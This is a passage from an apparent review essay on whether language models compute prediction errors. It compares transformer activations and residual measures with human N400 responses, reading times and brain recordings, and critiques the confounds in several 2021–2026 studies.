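One counterexample is enough to show that a signature doesn't prove a mechanism, so that conclusion applies to transformers too. The positive results are harder to transfer because they depend on pressures that a language model mostly doesn't face. Standard training doesn't penalize large activations, and information passes between layers almost without noise. Boominathan and Pitkow (2021), in *Phase transitions in when feedback is useful*, analysed a simple linear system in which messages between a higher and a lower level use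 energy and pick up noise. Sending predictions down helped only when the penalty from noise in the upward channel was moderate and the downward channel used less energy or was less noisy. If messages used no energy or had no noise, subtracting predictions brought no benefit. This theory gives no reason to expect a transformer to learn subtraction, but it covers only the energy and noise involved in sending messages, not every use a model might have for an error signal.

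Ordinary text also lacks the input noise that Gupta and Tabas varied. A transformer receives the exact token *sunlight*, so it doesn't need an earlier prediction to identify the word, though it may need one to settle the meaning of an ambiguous word such as *bank*. The Bach networks had to acquire predictions as a by-product, but a language model is trained directly to predict the next token, so the only open question is whether it compares its prediction with the token that arrives.

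The measurements would also need adapting for a transformer. A recurrent network updates one running state, so the distance that state moves is a natural candidate for an error signal. A transformer starts each position from the new token, so the difference between its vectors at *bakes* and *sunlight* largely reflects the difference between the words. Researchers would have to compare responses to the same item in different contexts, as in the brain experiments. Ali and colleagues also note that an unrolled version of their network, without shared weights, would lose the lateral and top-down flow of information that their result depends on.

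Decoding an error from a transformer would be more informative in one respect than decoding one from a recurrent network. Part of a recurrent network's old state can carry over into the new one, so an outdated prediction may still be there when the next input arrives, even if the network doesn't use it. In a transformer, the prediction made at *bakes* stays at that position, and a probe at *sunlight* can read it only if attention has copied it there or the layers have recomputed it from the context.

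## Comparisons with human reading and brain recordings

When someone reads *The baker bakes sunlight*, the voltage on their scalp becomes more negative about 400 milliseconds after *sunlight* appears. The change is much smaller when the last word is *bread*. Neuroscientists call this response the N400 and often interpret it as a prediction error. If language models compute prediction errors too, their activations might show something similar.

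The N400 reflects more than surprise. *LLMs Electrified* draws on a German experiment in which the N400 depended both on how strongly readers expected a word and on how closely the word was associated with its context. For example, *bread* is associated with *baker* even in a sentence where *bread* is unlikely. A later positive response, the P600, depended only on expectation. The N400 may also reflect how the brain fits a word into the sentence after reading it, which wouldn't require any prediction.

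### Semantic violations in Phi-2

*In Machina N400* (Zacharopoulos and Kyriakoglou, 2025) looked for a similar response in Phi-2, a model with 2.7 billion parameters and 32 layers. It used 1,520 sentences with the same structure, such as *The baker near the school bakes bread*. Half were implausible versions of the other half, with only the last word changed. For example, the baker bakes *sunlight* instead of *bread*, and painters create *gravity* instead of *murals*.

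For each sentence and each layer, the researchers averaged all activations across all tokens into a single number. They then trained a classifier to tell plausible from implausible sentences using that number alone. Adding the median, the variance and two measures of the distribution's shape did not reliably improve the classifier. It performed poorly in the lowest third of the layers and was reliably better than chance in layers 18 to 30. Its AUROC peaked at 0.723 in layer 22.

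Zacharopoulos and Kyriakoglou compare this late signal with theories of reading in which people work out a sentence's grammar before its meaning. They add that similar timing doesn't imply a similar mechanism.

The poor results in the early layers may only reflect the weakness of the probe. Each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so the two versions of a sentence have identical activations until the last word. If each word is one token, *bread* and the full stop are only a quarter of the tokens averaged, and positive and negative activations within them can cancel. A probe that used the whole vector at the last word could distinguish *sunlight* from *bread* even in the first layer, simply because they are different words.

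The different final words are also the main reason to doubt the positive result. If words like *sunlight* and *gravity* tend to be rarer or more abstract than *bread* and *murals*, their activations could differ on average in any sentence. Some may also split into more tokens, although Zacharopoulos and Kyriakoglou consider that variation negligible. The sentences come from a lexicon that gives each profession its own plausible and implausible objects, so the same object could appear in both the training and the test sentences, a risk the researchers acknowledge.

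They also measured the participation ratio, the effective number of dimensions along which the activations vary:

participation ratio = (Σ λ)² / Σ λ²

Each λ is the variance along one principal axis. Two axes with equal variance give a ratio of 2, while variances of 9 and 1 give about 1.2. In the first six layers, the ratio was higher for the implausible sentences, by up to 1.9 dimensions. The difference disappeared at layer 12 and then reversed slightly. Zacharopoulos and Kyriakoglou suggest that the model first explores a wider space and then settles on an interpretation. The early difference could also arise if the implausible objects were more varied, because the first layers still mostly represent the words themselves.

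The violation was always the last word, so the result may not hold for words in the middle of a text. Phi-2 couldn't learn that violations came last, because its weights were fixed and it read each sentence separately. The researchers tested only one model. They didn't compare the signal with the probability Phi-2 gave the final word or with the entropy of its prediction for that word, so the study doesn't show that the signal grows with surprise or tracks uncertainty.

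An oddball design would remove the confound with word identity, because the same item is expected in one context and unexpected in another. A simple version for text uses every object in both roles:

| Sentence | Final word expected? |
|---|---|
| The baker bakes bread. | yes |
| The baker bakes sunlight. | no |
| The botanist measures sunlight. | yes |
| The botanist measures bread. | no |

A linear probe that only recognised the final word would perform at chance here, but the expected words are more closely associated with their sentences than the unexpected words are. Researchers could remove that difference by adapting the local-global design to build the expectation within the text. An error signal should be stronger at the last word of *cup cup cup cup* after many lines of *cup cup cup spoon* than after many lines of *cup cup cup cup*.

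This kind of experiment is easier to run on language models than on human subjects, because researchers can read the probability the model gave to a word directly from its output. They can then choose cases where the word is equally surprising but the entropy of the model's prediction differs.

### Reading times and the layers of a model

Comparisons with human readers usually use a model's surprisal, the negative log of the probability it assigns to a word, rather than its activations. Researchers predict how long people spend on each word from its length, its frequency and the surprisal of the preceding words, then check how much the fit improves when they add the word's own surprisal. Larger models predict text better, but surprisal from their final layers often fits reading times worse than surprisal from smaller models.

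Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally*, suspected that the final layer was the problem. They tested 21 models with 14 million to 66 billion parameters, calculating surprise at every layer with the logit lens and, for 14 of the models, also with the tuned lens. Middle layers of the larger models fitted the human data at least as well as smaller models did.

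The best-fitting layer depended on what the researchers measured in people. In self-paced reading, people press a button to see each new word. In the Maze task, they choose which of two words can continue the sentence, which takes longer and requires more complete processing. Gaze duration is the time from first looking at a word to looking away from it. Some results with the tuned lens are shown below. Higher numbers mean that surprise improved the fit more, but only numbers in the same row can be compared.

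| Text and measure | First fifth of layers | Middle fifth | Last fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Stories, self-paced reading | 16.88 | 11.36 | 6.32 |
| Natural Stories, Maze | 9.70 | 24.15 | 39.63 |
| UCL corpus, gaze duration | 16.28 | 11.87 | 5.57 |
| UCL corpus, N400 | 11.31 | 16.19 | 37.11 |
| ZuCo corpus, N400 | 0.20 | 0.34 | 0.18 |
| Wlotko and Federmeier's sentences, N400 | 0.51 | 0.12 | 0.11 |

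The two Natural Stories rows use the same text but have opposite trends. Kuribayashi and colleagues conclude that early layers match fast human responses and later layers match slower ones, including the N400. But the N400 results are less consistent. The middle layers fit best in ZuCo, and the earliest fit best in Wlotko and Federmeier's data. The lens also affects which layers fit best. With the logit lens, the best fit to the UCL N400 data was in the first fifth of the layers.

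To get these numbers, the researcher takes a layer's prediction at *bakes*, before the model has received *sunlight*, and looks up the probability of *sunlight*. None of the numbers measures the model's response to an unexpected word.

*LLMs Electrified* compares activations with brain responses by checking whether items that produce similar activations also produce similar brain responses. Earlier layers corresponded more closely to association between words, and deeper layers to expectation. Activations already matched the N400 fairly well in the early and middle layers, and they matched both the N400 and the P600 increasingly well in deeper layers. This fits the German experiment, in which only the N400 depended on association. It also suggests that an early match with the N400 may have little to do with prediction.

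### How deep a word's prediction resolves

A word's surprise can settle in the first few layers or keep changing until the last. *The Depth of a Prediction* tests whether this affects reading. Its measure, resolution depth, is the average depth at which a word's surprise changes, with larger changes counting for more. If s(i) is the surprise at layer i of a model with L layers,

resolution depth = Σ [ ((i − ½)/L) × |s(i) − s(i−1)| ] / Σ |s(i) − s(i−1)|

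Take two words in a model with four layers. Both begin with a surprise of 12 bits and end with 4.

| Word | Input | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Resolution depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resolved early | 12 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0.19 |
| Resolved late | 12 | 12 | 10 | 8 | 4 | 0.69 |

One study tested ten GPT-2, OPT and Pythia models on 81,957 words from eight English reading corpora. People spent longer on words that the models resolved late, and on the words that followed them. The effect remained after the researchers accounted for final surprise, entropy and the best single layer.

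Resolution depth improved the fit on new text only slightly, by 0.00026 nats per word (a nat is the natural-logarithm equivalent of a bit). This is about a third of what entropy adds to the other measures and 2 per cent of what surprise adds to a basic model. The gain disappeared when the researchers shuffled the order of the layers, and untrained networks did not produce it.

The gain also came almost entirely from one corpus for GPT-2 and from another for Pythia. Treating the eight corpora as a sample of all such texts gives an average gain of 0.07, which is not reliably different from zero. When the researchers used the logit lens throughout and left out the input embedding, the gain was only 0.01.

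Among moderately surprising words in one corpus, the most common late-resolved ones included *and*, *in* and *to*. The immediate context often doesn't determine such words, and a model may need the structure of the whole sentence to predict them. Readers might be slow on them because the prediction takes more computation, or because human expectations resemble a mixture of the model's early and late predictions. Both explanations concern how a prediction forms, not how the model compares it with the next word. The study also cites evidence that people read more slowly when a word's activations depart from a path extrapolated from earlier words.

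Resolution depth calculated from entropy instead of surprise added nothing on the main measure of reading time. On total reading time, which includes rereading, it worked almost as well as the surprise-based version. The evidence is therefore mixed on whether the effect depends on the word that appeared or on the model's uncertainty before that word.

Two models can also fit human data about equally well while forming their predictions differently, so the fit can't be used to tell how a model forms them. In *surprisal is Not a Theory*, Buxó-Lugo, De Santo and colleagues (2026) compared small language models with people's guesses about how to finish 3,085 sentences. The final probabilities of GPT-2 and Pythia-160M correlated at 0.92. But through the logit lens, the probability of the human answers rose gradually across Pythia's layers, whereas in GPT-2 it changed sharply at the last one. The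 lens may have exaggerated this contrast, because GPT-2 uses the same matrix for its input and output tokens and Pythia does not.

### Evidence for a hierarchy of predictions

Neuroscientists have also used language models to measure how predictable words are in ordinary stories, without deliberate violations. *A hierarchy of linguistic predictions during natural language comprehension* (Heilbron, Armeni and colleagues, 2022) analysed existing scalp recordings of 19 people who had listened to an hour of *The Old Man and the Sea*. Three other people listened to nine hours of Sherlock Holmes stories during magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the magnetic fields that brain activity produces. The study used GPT-2 to estimate the probability of every word.

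The researchers compared three accounts of the recordings. In the first, the brain makes no predictions. In the second, it predicts a word only when the context makes that word very likely. In the third, it predicts continuously, and its response to each word is larger the more surprising the word is. The third account predicted the recordings best. Surprising words produced a more negative voltage that peaked at 400 milliseconds, much like the N400.

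Heilbron and colleagues then separated GPT-2's predictions into types. For grammar, they calculated how surprising each word's part of speech was. For meaning, they averaged the vectors of all the predicted words, weighted by probability, and compared the result with the vector of the actual word. They also calculated how surprising each speech sound was. Each type of prediction error explained some brain activity that the others did not. Unexpected sounds and parts of speech affected the brain's response between about 100 and 500 milliseconds, while the effects of errors of meaning were clearest between 600 and 1,100 milliseconds.

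The last part of the study tested whether expectations about words influence expectations about sounds. After hearing *br*, a listener could weigh *bread*, *brown* and *bring* by how common they are, or by how likely they are after *The baker bakes*. Predictions that used the context matched the recordings better in both groups. Hierarchical predictive coding requires this kind of influence from a higher level on a lower one. But the analysis doesn't model how the brain produces the combined prediction, so it doesn't show that a higher area sends predictions to a lower one. It also provides no evidence about prediction errors inside GPT-2, which the researchers used only to measure how expected each word was.

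Caucheteux, Gramfort and King (2023), in *Evidence of a predictive coding hierarchy in the human brain*, compared GPT-2's activations with functional MRI scans of 304 people, who each listened to about 26 minutes of stories on average. For each location in the brain, they fitted a linear regression to predict the recorded signal from the activations in GPT-2's eighth layer. The brain score is the correlation between the predicted and actual signals in new data. It was 0.23 in the best location, about 60 per cent of the highest score possible given the noise in the recordings.

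The researchers then also gave the regression the activations for seven upcoming words. They reasoned that if the brain predicts further ahead than GPT-2 does, these words should supply some of the information the model lacks. The improvement was largest when the window ended eight words ahead, or about three seconds of speech. On average, the brain score rose by 23 per cent.

The upcoming words that improved the fit to the brain recordings were more distant for frontal areas than for temporal areas. The best layer for representing those words was also deeper for frontal and parietal areas than for areas that process sound. Adding random vectors instead of the upcoming words didn't improve the fit. When the researchers trained GPT-2 to predict its own eighth-layer activations eight words ahead, its fit improved by just over 2 per cent in some frontal and parietal areas.

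These results suggest that the brain predicts at several distances and levels of abstraction. They provide little evidence about error signals, because the regression used representations of upcoming words rather than the difference between those words and a prediction.

### How language can imitate prediction

Neighbouring words are related, so brain activity that seems to anticipate a word may only reflect the word the listener is hearing now. Goldstein and colleagues (2022), in *Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep language models*, reported signs of upcoming words in recordings from electrodes inside the skull. A word's vector predicted activity up to 800 milliseconds before the word began. The effect was stronger for predictable words, which seemed to confirm that the brain was anticipating them.

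Schönmann, Szewczyk and colleagues (2026) offer a simpler explanation in *Stimulus dependencies—rather than next-word prediction—can explain pre-onset brain encoding*. Suppose a listener hears *Sherlock Holmes*. A regression given the vector for *Holmes* can learn to predict the brain's response to *Sherlock*, because the two words often occur together. The analysis would then seem to find *Holmes* in the brain before the narrator says it, even if the brain represented only the current word.

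The researchers found both effects in the MEG recordings of the three Sherlock Holmes listeners. They then replaced the brain data with vectors for the individual words and with the sound of the audiobook, neither of which can anticipate upcoming words. Both effects appeared again. A word's vector predicted the sound just before that word, and did so better for predictable words. Even random vectors that only identified each word could predict the earlier sound.

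Two standard corrections failed to solve the problem. One removes every word pair that occurs more than once. The other subtracts from each word's vector the part that is linearly predictable from the previous word's vector. But the altered vector still identifies *Holmes*, and *Sherlock* still comes just before *Holmes* in the audiobook, so the regression can relearn the connection.

A second set of brain recordings used computer-generated speech, which has fewer acoustic links between neighbouring words. Predictable words had no clear advantage in either the brain recordings or the sound of the speech.

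Schönmann and colleagues leave open the possibility that the brain makes predictions. Their objection does not affect an earlier finding by Heilbron, who worked on both studies, that brain responses after a word depend on how surprising the word is. They suggest that activity before a word could still be evidence of prediction if that activity were easier to predict than the stimulus alone would allow, but their MEG data did not meet that standard.

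Azizpour, Westner and colleagues (2026), in *Reassessing prediction in the brain*, disagree about the corrections but also doubt that these signals are predictions. They analysed the same MEG recordings, as well as intracranial recordings from nine patients listening to a 30-minute podcast. Vectors still predicted activity before a word after the researchers removed information about the previous eight words. They therefore argue that relationships between neighbouring vectors cannot explain the effect. Schönmann and colleagues' audiobook results weaken this argument, because a similar correction failed there.

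Azizpour and colleagues also tested whether brain activity before a word had the same form as activity after it. They trained a regression on activity about 300 milliseconds after each word began, then applied it to earlier activity. It worked only for, at most, about the last 400 milliseconds before the word. Even this overlap disappeared when the researchers removed the correlation between activity before and after the word. If the brain were activating its usual representation of the word early, the overlap should have been much greater.

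Finally, they repeated the central test of Caucheteux and colleagues with these faster recordings. Adding the next word improved the fit only about 250 milliseconds after the current word began, when the listener was usually already hearing that next word. Adding earlier words did help, which suggests that the brain keeps processing words after they end.

There are good reasons not to treat this as a refutation. Caucheteux and colleagues used functional MRI, which measures slow changes in blood flow, and averaged the words within each scan. Azizpour and colleagues accept that their recordings may have missed slower predictions about the general meaning of what comes next. The editors of *eLife*, which published the study, called its evidence incomplete. One of their concerns is that the brain may represent a predicted word differently from a heard one, in which case a regression trained on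 responses to heard words would miss the prediction.

### Layer depth and the levels of the brain

Both a transformer and the cortex process language in stages, so researchers have often asked whether the stages correspond. If they do, early layers should fit sensory areas best, and deeper layers should fit areas that combine information over longer stretches of text. *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) found little sign of this pattern in functional MRI recordings of 49 people who listened to *The Little Prince* in English, 35 in Mandarin and 28 in French.

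They compared activity in 416 brain regions with the 12 layers of multilingual BERT, a language model that processes the words on both sides of each word. In most regions, most pairs of layers fitted the activity about equally well, even though the activations changed considerably with depth. Where one layer did fit best, the layers followed no consistent order. Early layers best matched part of the temporal lobe in Mandarin, frontal regions in English and occipital regions in French. GPT-2 gave similar results. In Mistral 7B, the layers differed more, but only in some regions and without a steady progression from sensory to higher areas.

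Yang and colleagues' result undermines the assumption that a signal in the middle of a model corresponds to the middle of the cortical hierarchy. It is also a reason for caution about treating Phi-2's layer 22 as the equivalent of 400 milliseconds. The result does not directly contradict Caucheteux and colleagues, because the two studies measured different things. Yang and colleagues measured how well each layer's ordinary activations fitted the brain recordings, while Caucheteux and colleagues measured which layers gave the most useful information about upcoming words.

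Yang and colleagues then compared each layer's average surprise with its average brain score. Surprise fell steadily with depth and dropped sharply at the last layer, but the brain scores followed a different curve. The researchers conclude that prediction is not the main reason the model fits the brain. This test is limited because BERT calculates the probability of a hidden word using the words after it as well as before it, so its surprise differs from that of a listener, who has heard only the earlier words. The test also uses only one average per layer, so it cannot show whether individual surprising words produce stronger responses.

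### Why a match is not evidence of prediction errors

Surprise calculated from a model's output can predict the N400 even if the model never represents surprise internally. For example, surprise calculated from a table of how often one word follows another could also correlate with reading times, but the table has no activations that could represent an error.

Matches between activations and brain recordings have a different weakness, which is that the regression can succeed because the model and the brain represent the same features of the text. In a study by Singh, Antonello and colleagues, which *Open reviews* (2026) discusses, an AI system answered 35 plain-language questions about each moment of a story. The answers predicted functional MRI activity about as well as the much larger vectors from a language model. Yang and colleagues likewise found that static word vectors fitted brain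 recordings at least as well as BERT's output layer. Static vectors cannot contain a prediction error, because they are the same whatever words come before. BERT's output layer did add information beyond its own input vectors in 46 brain regions, but context can contribute in many ways that involve no prediction error.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Map Brain-LLM Alignment onto Cortical Semantic Topography*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) reached a similar result by splitting the activations of GPT-2 XL and Llama-3.1-8B into features. The features for meaning were enough to recover 94 per cent of the best fit to the brain. Those features did not include a separate group that followed the entropy of the model's predictions, so most of the match does not require the features most directly related to the model's uncertainty.

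Even if brain activity contains prediction errors, a match with a model's activations doesn't show that the model computes them. As with the decoders for small networks, the regression itself may compare the new word with what the context made likely.

Antonello (2026), in *Language Models*, points out that these methods are all correlational and recommends adding experiments that test causes. For a language model, the surprise signal that appears in its activations after a word arrives would be a better starting point. Researchers could check whether that signal predicts the N400 beyond what the word's identity, its association with the context and the output surprise already explain. They could then change the signal inside the model to see whether later processing depends on it, which they cannot do with a score calculated from the output.

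## Prediction residuals computed from activations

A researcher can calculate a prediction error from a model's activations without knowing whether the model computes one. The method is to build a predictor g that estimates an activation from others, either at earlier positions or in lower layers, and to subtract the estimate from the actual value:

residual = h(ℓ, t) − g(other activations)

The researcher chooses a function g to predict the activation and computes the difference between its prediction and the actual activation, so the result is an analyst-defined residual, like the one Gupta and Tabas computed for their Bach networks. A large residual shows that g failed to predict the activation, but it doesn't show that the model itself made a wrong prediction.

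The residuals depend heavily on the quality of the predictor. Suppose one direction in a layer has the value +1 when *bread* arrives and −1 when *cakes* arrives, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. The best forecast is the average value, 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. A weak predictor that ignores the context might forecast 0.

| Word that arrives | Activation | Residual from the best forecast | Residual from the weak forecast |
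|---|---|---|---|
| bread | +1 | +0.2 | +1 |
| cakes | −1 | −1.8 | −1 |

With the best forecast, the unexpected word leaves a residual nine times as large as the expected one. With the weak forecast the two are equally large, so their size no longer shows which word was unexpected. The average squared residual also rises, from 0.36 to 1. In general,

average squared residual = average squared error of the best forecast + average squared gap between g and the best forecast

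The last term comes entirely from the researcher's predictor. It plays the same role as the divergence in the formula for average surprise.

### Temporal Feature Analysis

An ordinary sparse autoencoder processes each token separately, although neighbouring tokens usually share a topic, a speaker and a style. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, developed Temporal Feature Analysis to separate this shared content from what is new at each token. It splits an activation into two parts that use the same dictionary of features, D:

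h(t) ≈ D z_p(t) + D z_n(t)

The predictable part, z_p, comes from an attention layer that the researchers train themselves. This layer compares the current activation with each earlier one, converts the matches into weights, and takes a weighted average of the earlier activations' features. The researchers subtract the result from h(t) and encode the remainder with a standard sparse autoencoder, which gives the novel part, z_n. Training minimises

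average of |h(t) − D(z_p(t) + z_n(t))|² + λ R(z_n(t))

where R penalises the novel part for using many features. The predictable part can use as many as it needs.

The predictable part is not a true forecast, because the current activation helps to choose the weights. When the model processes *sunlight*, the attention layer may give more weight to an earlier mention of the weather, which changes the "prediction" based on the word it was supposed to predict. The residual is the content of *sunlight* that the method could not assemble from the context, which may be much less than the content that nobody could have predicted at *bakes*.

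The same problem affects Lubana and colleagues' finding that the activations of the preceding 500 tokens explain up to 80 per cent of the variance in the current one. They got this figure by fitting a weighted sum of the earlier activations to the current activation, which they already had. A close fit doesn't show that the weights could have been chosen in advance. Even 500 random directions would explain about 22 per cent of the variance in a vector with no preferred direction in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B, one of the models they studied. The 80 per cent is therefore an upper limit on what weighted sums of these activations could predict.

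The trained analyser gives a better idea of how much the context contributes. The table shows the percentage of variance explained in Gemma-2-2B's activations.

| Text | Attention part trained alone | Both parts trained together | Predictable part of the joint version | Novel part of the joint version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | 29 | 73 | 11 | 64 |
| Web text | 40 | 79 | 17 | 66 |
| Computer code | 33 | 75 | 14 | 65 |

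In the joint version, the predictable part supplies 74 to 81 per cent of the reconstruction's length but explains little of the variance. This is possible because much of an activation is nearly constant from one token to the next. The predictable part captures this stable component, and the novel part captures most of the changes.

How much ends up in each part also depends on training. The objective rewards the sum of the two parts and doesn't require the predictable part to be accurate by itself, so the parts compete. Lubana and colleagues saw the novel part dominate early in training before the predictable part took over. In Llama models, the novel part often took over again until the researchers changed the rule that limits its active features. In a layer about 81 per cent of the way through Llama 3.1 8B, the predictable part never dominated. The researchers suggest that deep layers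 discard context that is no longer useful for predicting the next token. If so, a larger novel part in a deep layer wouldn't mean that the text was more surprising there.

### Events and garden-path sentences

Lubana and colleagues tested whether the predictable part follows a story's structure by having GPT-5 write 50 short stories with abrupt changes of event and label the boundaries. The predictable parts of two tokens were much more alike when both tokens came from the same event. The novel parts generally had low similarity and seemed to emphasise sudden changes in the narrative.

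Some of this smoothness is built in, because neighbouring tokens can draw on almost the same earlier tokens, which makes their averages similar. The attention part trained alone also produced blocks that resembled events, although less clearly. A prediction error should be large at the first word of a new event and smaller once the event is under way. Comparing similarities doesn't measure that, because two novel parts can differ in content but have the same size.

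Garden-path sentences are a sharper test because they lead the reader towards a wrong interpretation. In *The old man the boat*, most readers take *man* as a noun until the second *the* forces them to read it as a verb. Lubana and colleagues grouped the words in such sentences by the similarity of their codes. The groups matched the correct reading when the codes came from the predictable part, but matched the misleading one when they came from standard sparse autoencoders. Across 50 garden-path sentences and 50 unambiguous versions, the similarities between phrases hardly changed for the predictable part but changed a lot for the novel part.

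The model's activation at *man* doesn't depend on the words that follow, so the correct grouping must come from the later words' codes. The results suggest that the predictable part carries grammatical context. But testing for prediction error would require comparing the size of the novel part at the second *the* with its size at the same word in the unambiguous sentence.

The strongest evidence that the model uses either part also concerns the predictable part. The researchers gave the model a random walk over a grid of nine words, from which it learned which words were neighbours. They then replaced the last token's representation with that of another word in the grid. When they replaced the predictable part, the next-token predictions shifted as expected for four of the nine words. Predictions for two of those four also shifted when they edited the novel part.

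### Trajectory extrapolation error

A much simpler predictor draws a straight line. Barenholtz (2026), in *Trajectory Dynamics in Language Model Hidden States Predict Human Processing Costs*, treats the activations at successive words as points on a path. A line fitted to the last three points gives a forecast for the next:

forecast = [4h(t−1) + h(t−2) − 2h(t−3)] / 3

Trajectory extrapolation error is the straight-line distance from this forecast to the actual activation. If one coordinate had the values 2, 3 and 7, the forecast for it would be 9. An actual value of 5 would then contribute an error of 4. The main analysis used layer 6 of GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers and 768 coordinates in each activation.

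Barenholtz tested whether this error helps to predict how long people spend on each word, using self-paced reading times from 181 people for the roughly 10,000 words of Natural Stories. The correlation between the error and surprise was 0.044, so each accounts for about 0.2 per cent of the variation in the other. Compared with unsurprising words with a small error, people spent on average 0.8 per cent longer on unsurprising words with a large error and 4 per cent longer on surprising words with a small error.

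The effect was smaller still in a regression that included surprise, word length, word frequency and the size of the model's last step. Reading times were about 0.1 per cent longer for each standard deviation increase in the error, or 0.3 milliseconds on a word that takes 300. Adding the error to the regression with surprise improved the Akaike information criterion, a measure of fit that penalises extra predictors, by only 2.5 points for GPT-2 Small. It improved by 67.0 points for Pythia-160M and 13.3 for Pythia-410M, using 100 of the participants.

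In garden-path sentences such as *The horse raced past the barn fell*, the error was substantially higher at the word that ends the ambiguity than at the same word in an unambiguous version. Mismatch scaling requires this kind of comparison, although the unambiguous version contains an extra marker that could also change the path. The error predicted reading times at that word and the next two, improving the fit by 10.7 points for GPT-2 Small, 1.6 for GPT-2 Medium and 13.1 for GPT-2 Large. Surprise did not improve the fit for GPT-2 Small.

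But there were only 24 sets of sentences, and the effect weakened when Barenholtz allowed for differences in difficulty between them. It also varied erratically with the number of earlier words. At layer 6 of GPT-2 Small, the improvement was 10.7 points with three earlier words, zero with five and 31.4 with seven. The effect in Natural Stories, by contrast, remained after a correction for differences between words and stories.

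### Displacement and direction

The extrapolation error could simply reflect how far the activation moves between words, so Barenholtz added this displacement, |h(t) − h(t−1)|, to the regression as a control. With GPT-2 Small, a larger displacement predicted faster reading, while a larger extrapolation error predicted slower reading. Barenholtz concludes that a large move speeds reading if it continues the activation's path and slows reading if it departs from that path. But with the Pythia models, both measures predicted reading times in the same direction, so the opposite signs do not hold for all language models.

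Barenholtz also tested whether the path has a consistent direction by comparing the direction of the fitted line with that of the next move. The measure was the absolute cosine, which is 1 for parallel directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The average was 0.44 at layer 6, far above the 0.029 expected for random vectors. Barenholtz takes this as evidence of continuity that lasts about one word.

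Random vectors are the wrong baseline here because the line's slope and the next move both contain h(t−1), with opposite signs. The slope is half of h(t−1) − h(t−3), and the next move is h(t) − h(t−1), so the two are related even if successive activations are not. For independent activations, the cosine would be about −0.5, or 0.5 when the sign is dropped. Fitting the line to five words lowers the expected value to 0.45 and the measured value to 0.39. The move one word later shares no term with the slope, and the measured value drops to 0.10. Layer 6 may therefore have no momentum, and many of the moves may turn back.

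The final layer is different. The value there is 0.61 for the next move and stays at 0.54 for later ones. A few coordinates with very large values could produce this. *Linguistic boundaries emerge from pressure-constrained processing dynamics* (2026) also measures how far activations move from word to word, and it guards against differences of scale by standardising each coordinate within each story before computing distances or angles.

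A straight line is a poor predictor if the path doesn't tend to keep moving in the same direction. If activations were independent, the line's average squared error would be 3.3 times that of always guessing the average activation. Even if each activation were the previous one plus an independent step, the line's squared error would be about 1.6 times that of guessing no change. Most of the residual could then come from using a straight line to predict.

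Unsurprising words with large errors included many connectives, such as *and*, *as* and *that*. Barenholtz argues that connectives open a new grammatical unit and so redirect the path. Even without a failed prediction, their errors may be large just because their activations differ from those of the nouns and verbs around them, since a middle layer still contains information about the current word.

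According to Barenholtz, the activations reflect the short-range continuity of human text, and the model recomputes its prediction from the whole context at every word without using the activations' path. Barenholtz does not claim that the model computes the error. The measure may be informative about human readers even if GPT-2 has no error signal of this kind.

### A related measure that was compared with entropy

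Curvature measures how sharply the path of activations bends. *Representational Curvature Modulates Behavioral Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (King, Fedorenko and Hosseini, 2026) calculates the angle between successive steps along this path, averages it over three recent bends, and compares this average with the entropy of the next-token distribution in GPT-2 XL and Pythia-2.8B. The idea is that a straight path is easier to extend, so the model should be more certain about what comes next.

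The correlation between curvature and entropy was positive but peaked at only about 0.15, which corresponds to roughly 2 per cent of the variation in entropy. It was highest around the middle layers, where the paths are straightest. It was weak early in Pythia's training and rose as the paths became straighter. The researchers also tested whether curvature helps predict entropy beyond what token frequency already predicts.

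King and colleagues tested whether the path's curvature affects the prediction by making many small changes to single activations. Changes in random directions altered the curvature but had no consistent effect on entropy. When they restricted the changes to the directions in which the path was already moving, entropy tended to be higher when curvature was greater.

King and colleagues also trained small GPT-2 models with a penalty on curvature. These models had slightly lower entropy than ordinary ones and about the same loss on new text. Because the loss is the average surprise, lower entropy with the same loss means more excess surprise. That would make a well-calibrated model overconfident, but it could improve the calibration of an underconfident one. They leave the effect on calibration open.

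Curvature describes the path up to *bakes*, while the entropy concerns the word after it, so curvature isn't a prediction error. The comparison still shows that researchers can easily test path measures against uncertainty, and that even a related measure designed with entropy in mind tracks it only weakly.

### The residual between layers

The third kind of residual uses depth instead of position. Guo and colleagues, who split GPT-2 XL's activations into features to compare them with brain scans, added an exploratory analysis of what they call semantic prediction errors. For feature i in layer ℓ, with activation f, the error is

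ε_i(ℓ) = f_i(ℓ) − [α_i f_π(i)(ℓ−4) + β_i]

Here π(i) is the feature four layers below whose direction is most similar to that of feature i, and α and β are the slope and intercept of a fitted line. If the line predicts an activation of 3 and the actual activation is 5, the error is 2. The main analysis predicted the activations of about 6,700 meaning-related features in layer 24 from their matches in layer 20. For 72 per cent of layer 24's features, the best match had a cosine similarity above 0.5.

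The brain data came from eight people who each listened to about six hours of stories during functional MRI. The layer-24 features for meaning predicted brain activity with an average correlation of 0.285. Adding the errors raised the average to 0.303, and the correlation improved for seven of the eight people. Guo and colleagues call this preliminary evidence that the brain represents both what is present and how unexpected it is.

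A simpler explanation is that the errors bring in information from layer 20. A linear regression that gives weight a to a layer-24 feature and weight b to its error computes

a f(24) + b [f(24) − α f(20) − β] = (a + b) f(24) − bα f(20) − bβ

This is a weighted sum of the two layers' features and a constant. The same regression could therefore make the same predictions from the original features, without computing errors, although the penalty on large weights would act somewhat differently. Guo and colleagues do not report the necessary control, a regression on both layers' features. All the layer-24 features together, including those for grammar, had already reached 0.304 without prediction errors as inputs.

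The gain fell to 0.012 when the researchers predicted from eight layers below, and to 0.008 when they predicted from twelve. That fits the simpler explanation, since features for meaning in lower layers predict brain activity less well. A nonlinear predictor reduced the original gain to 0.014. Its errors are no longer a weighted sum of the two layers' features, but they can still carry information from layer 20. Like any residual across depth, they can also be large for an expected word.

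### What each residual can test

| | Temporal Feature Analysis | Trajectory extrapolation error | Cross-layer feature residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Axis | Positions | Positions | Depth |
| Predictor | Attention over earlier activations, guided by the current one | Line through three earlier activations | One matched feature four layers below |
| Signatures it could help test | Mismatch scaling, level separation | Mismatch scaling, level separation | Mismatch scaling in a matched design, level separation |
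| Compared with surprise | No | Yes, correlation of 0.044 | No |
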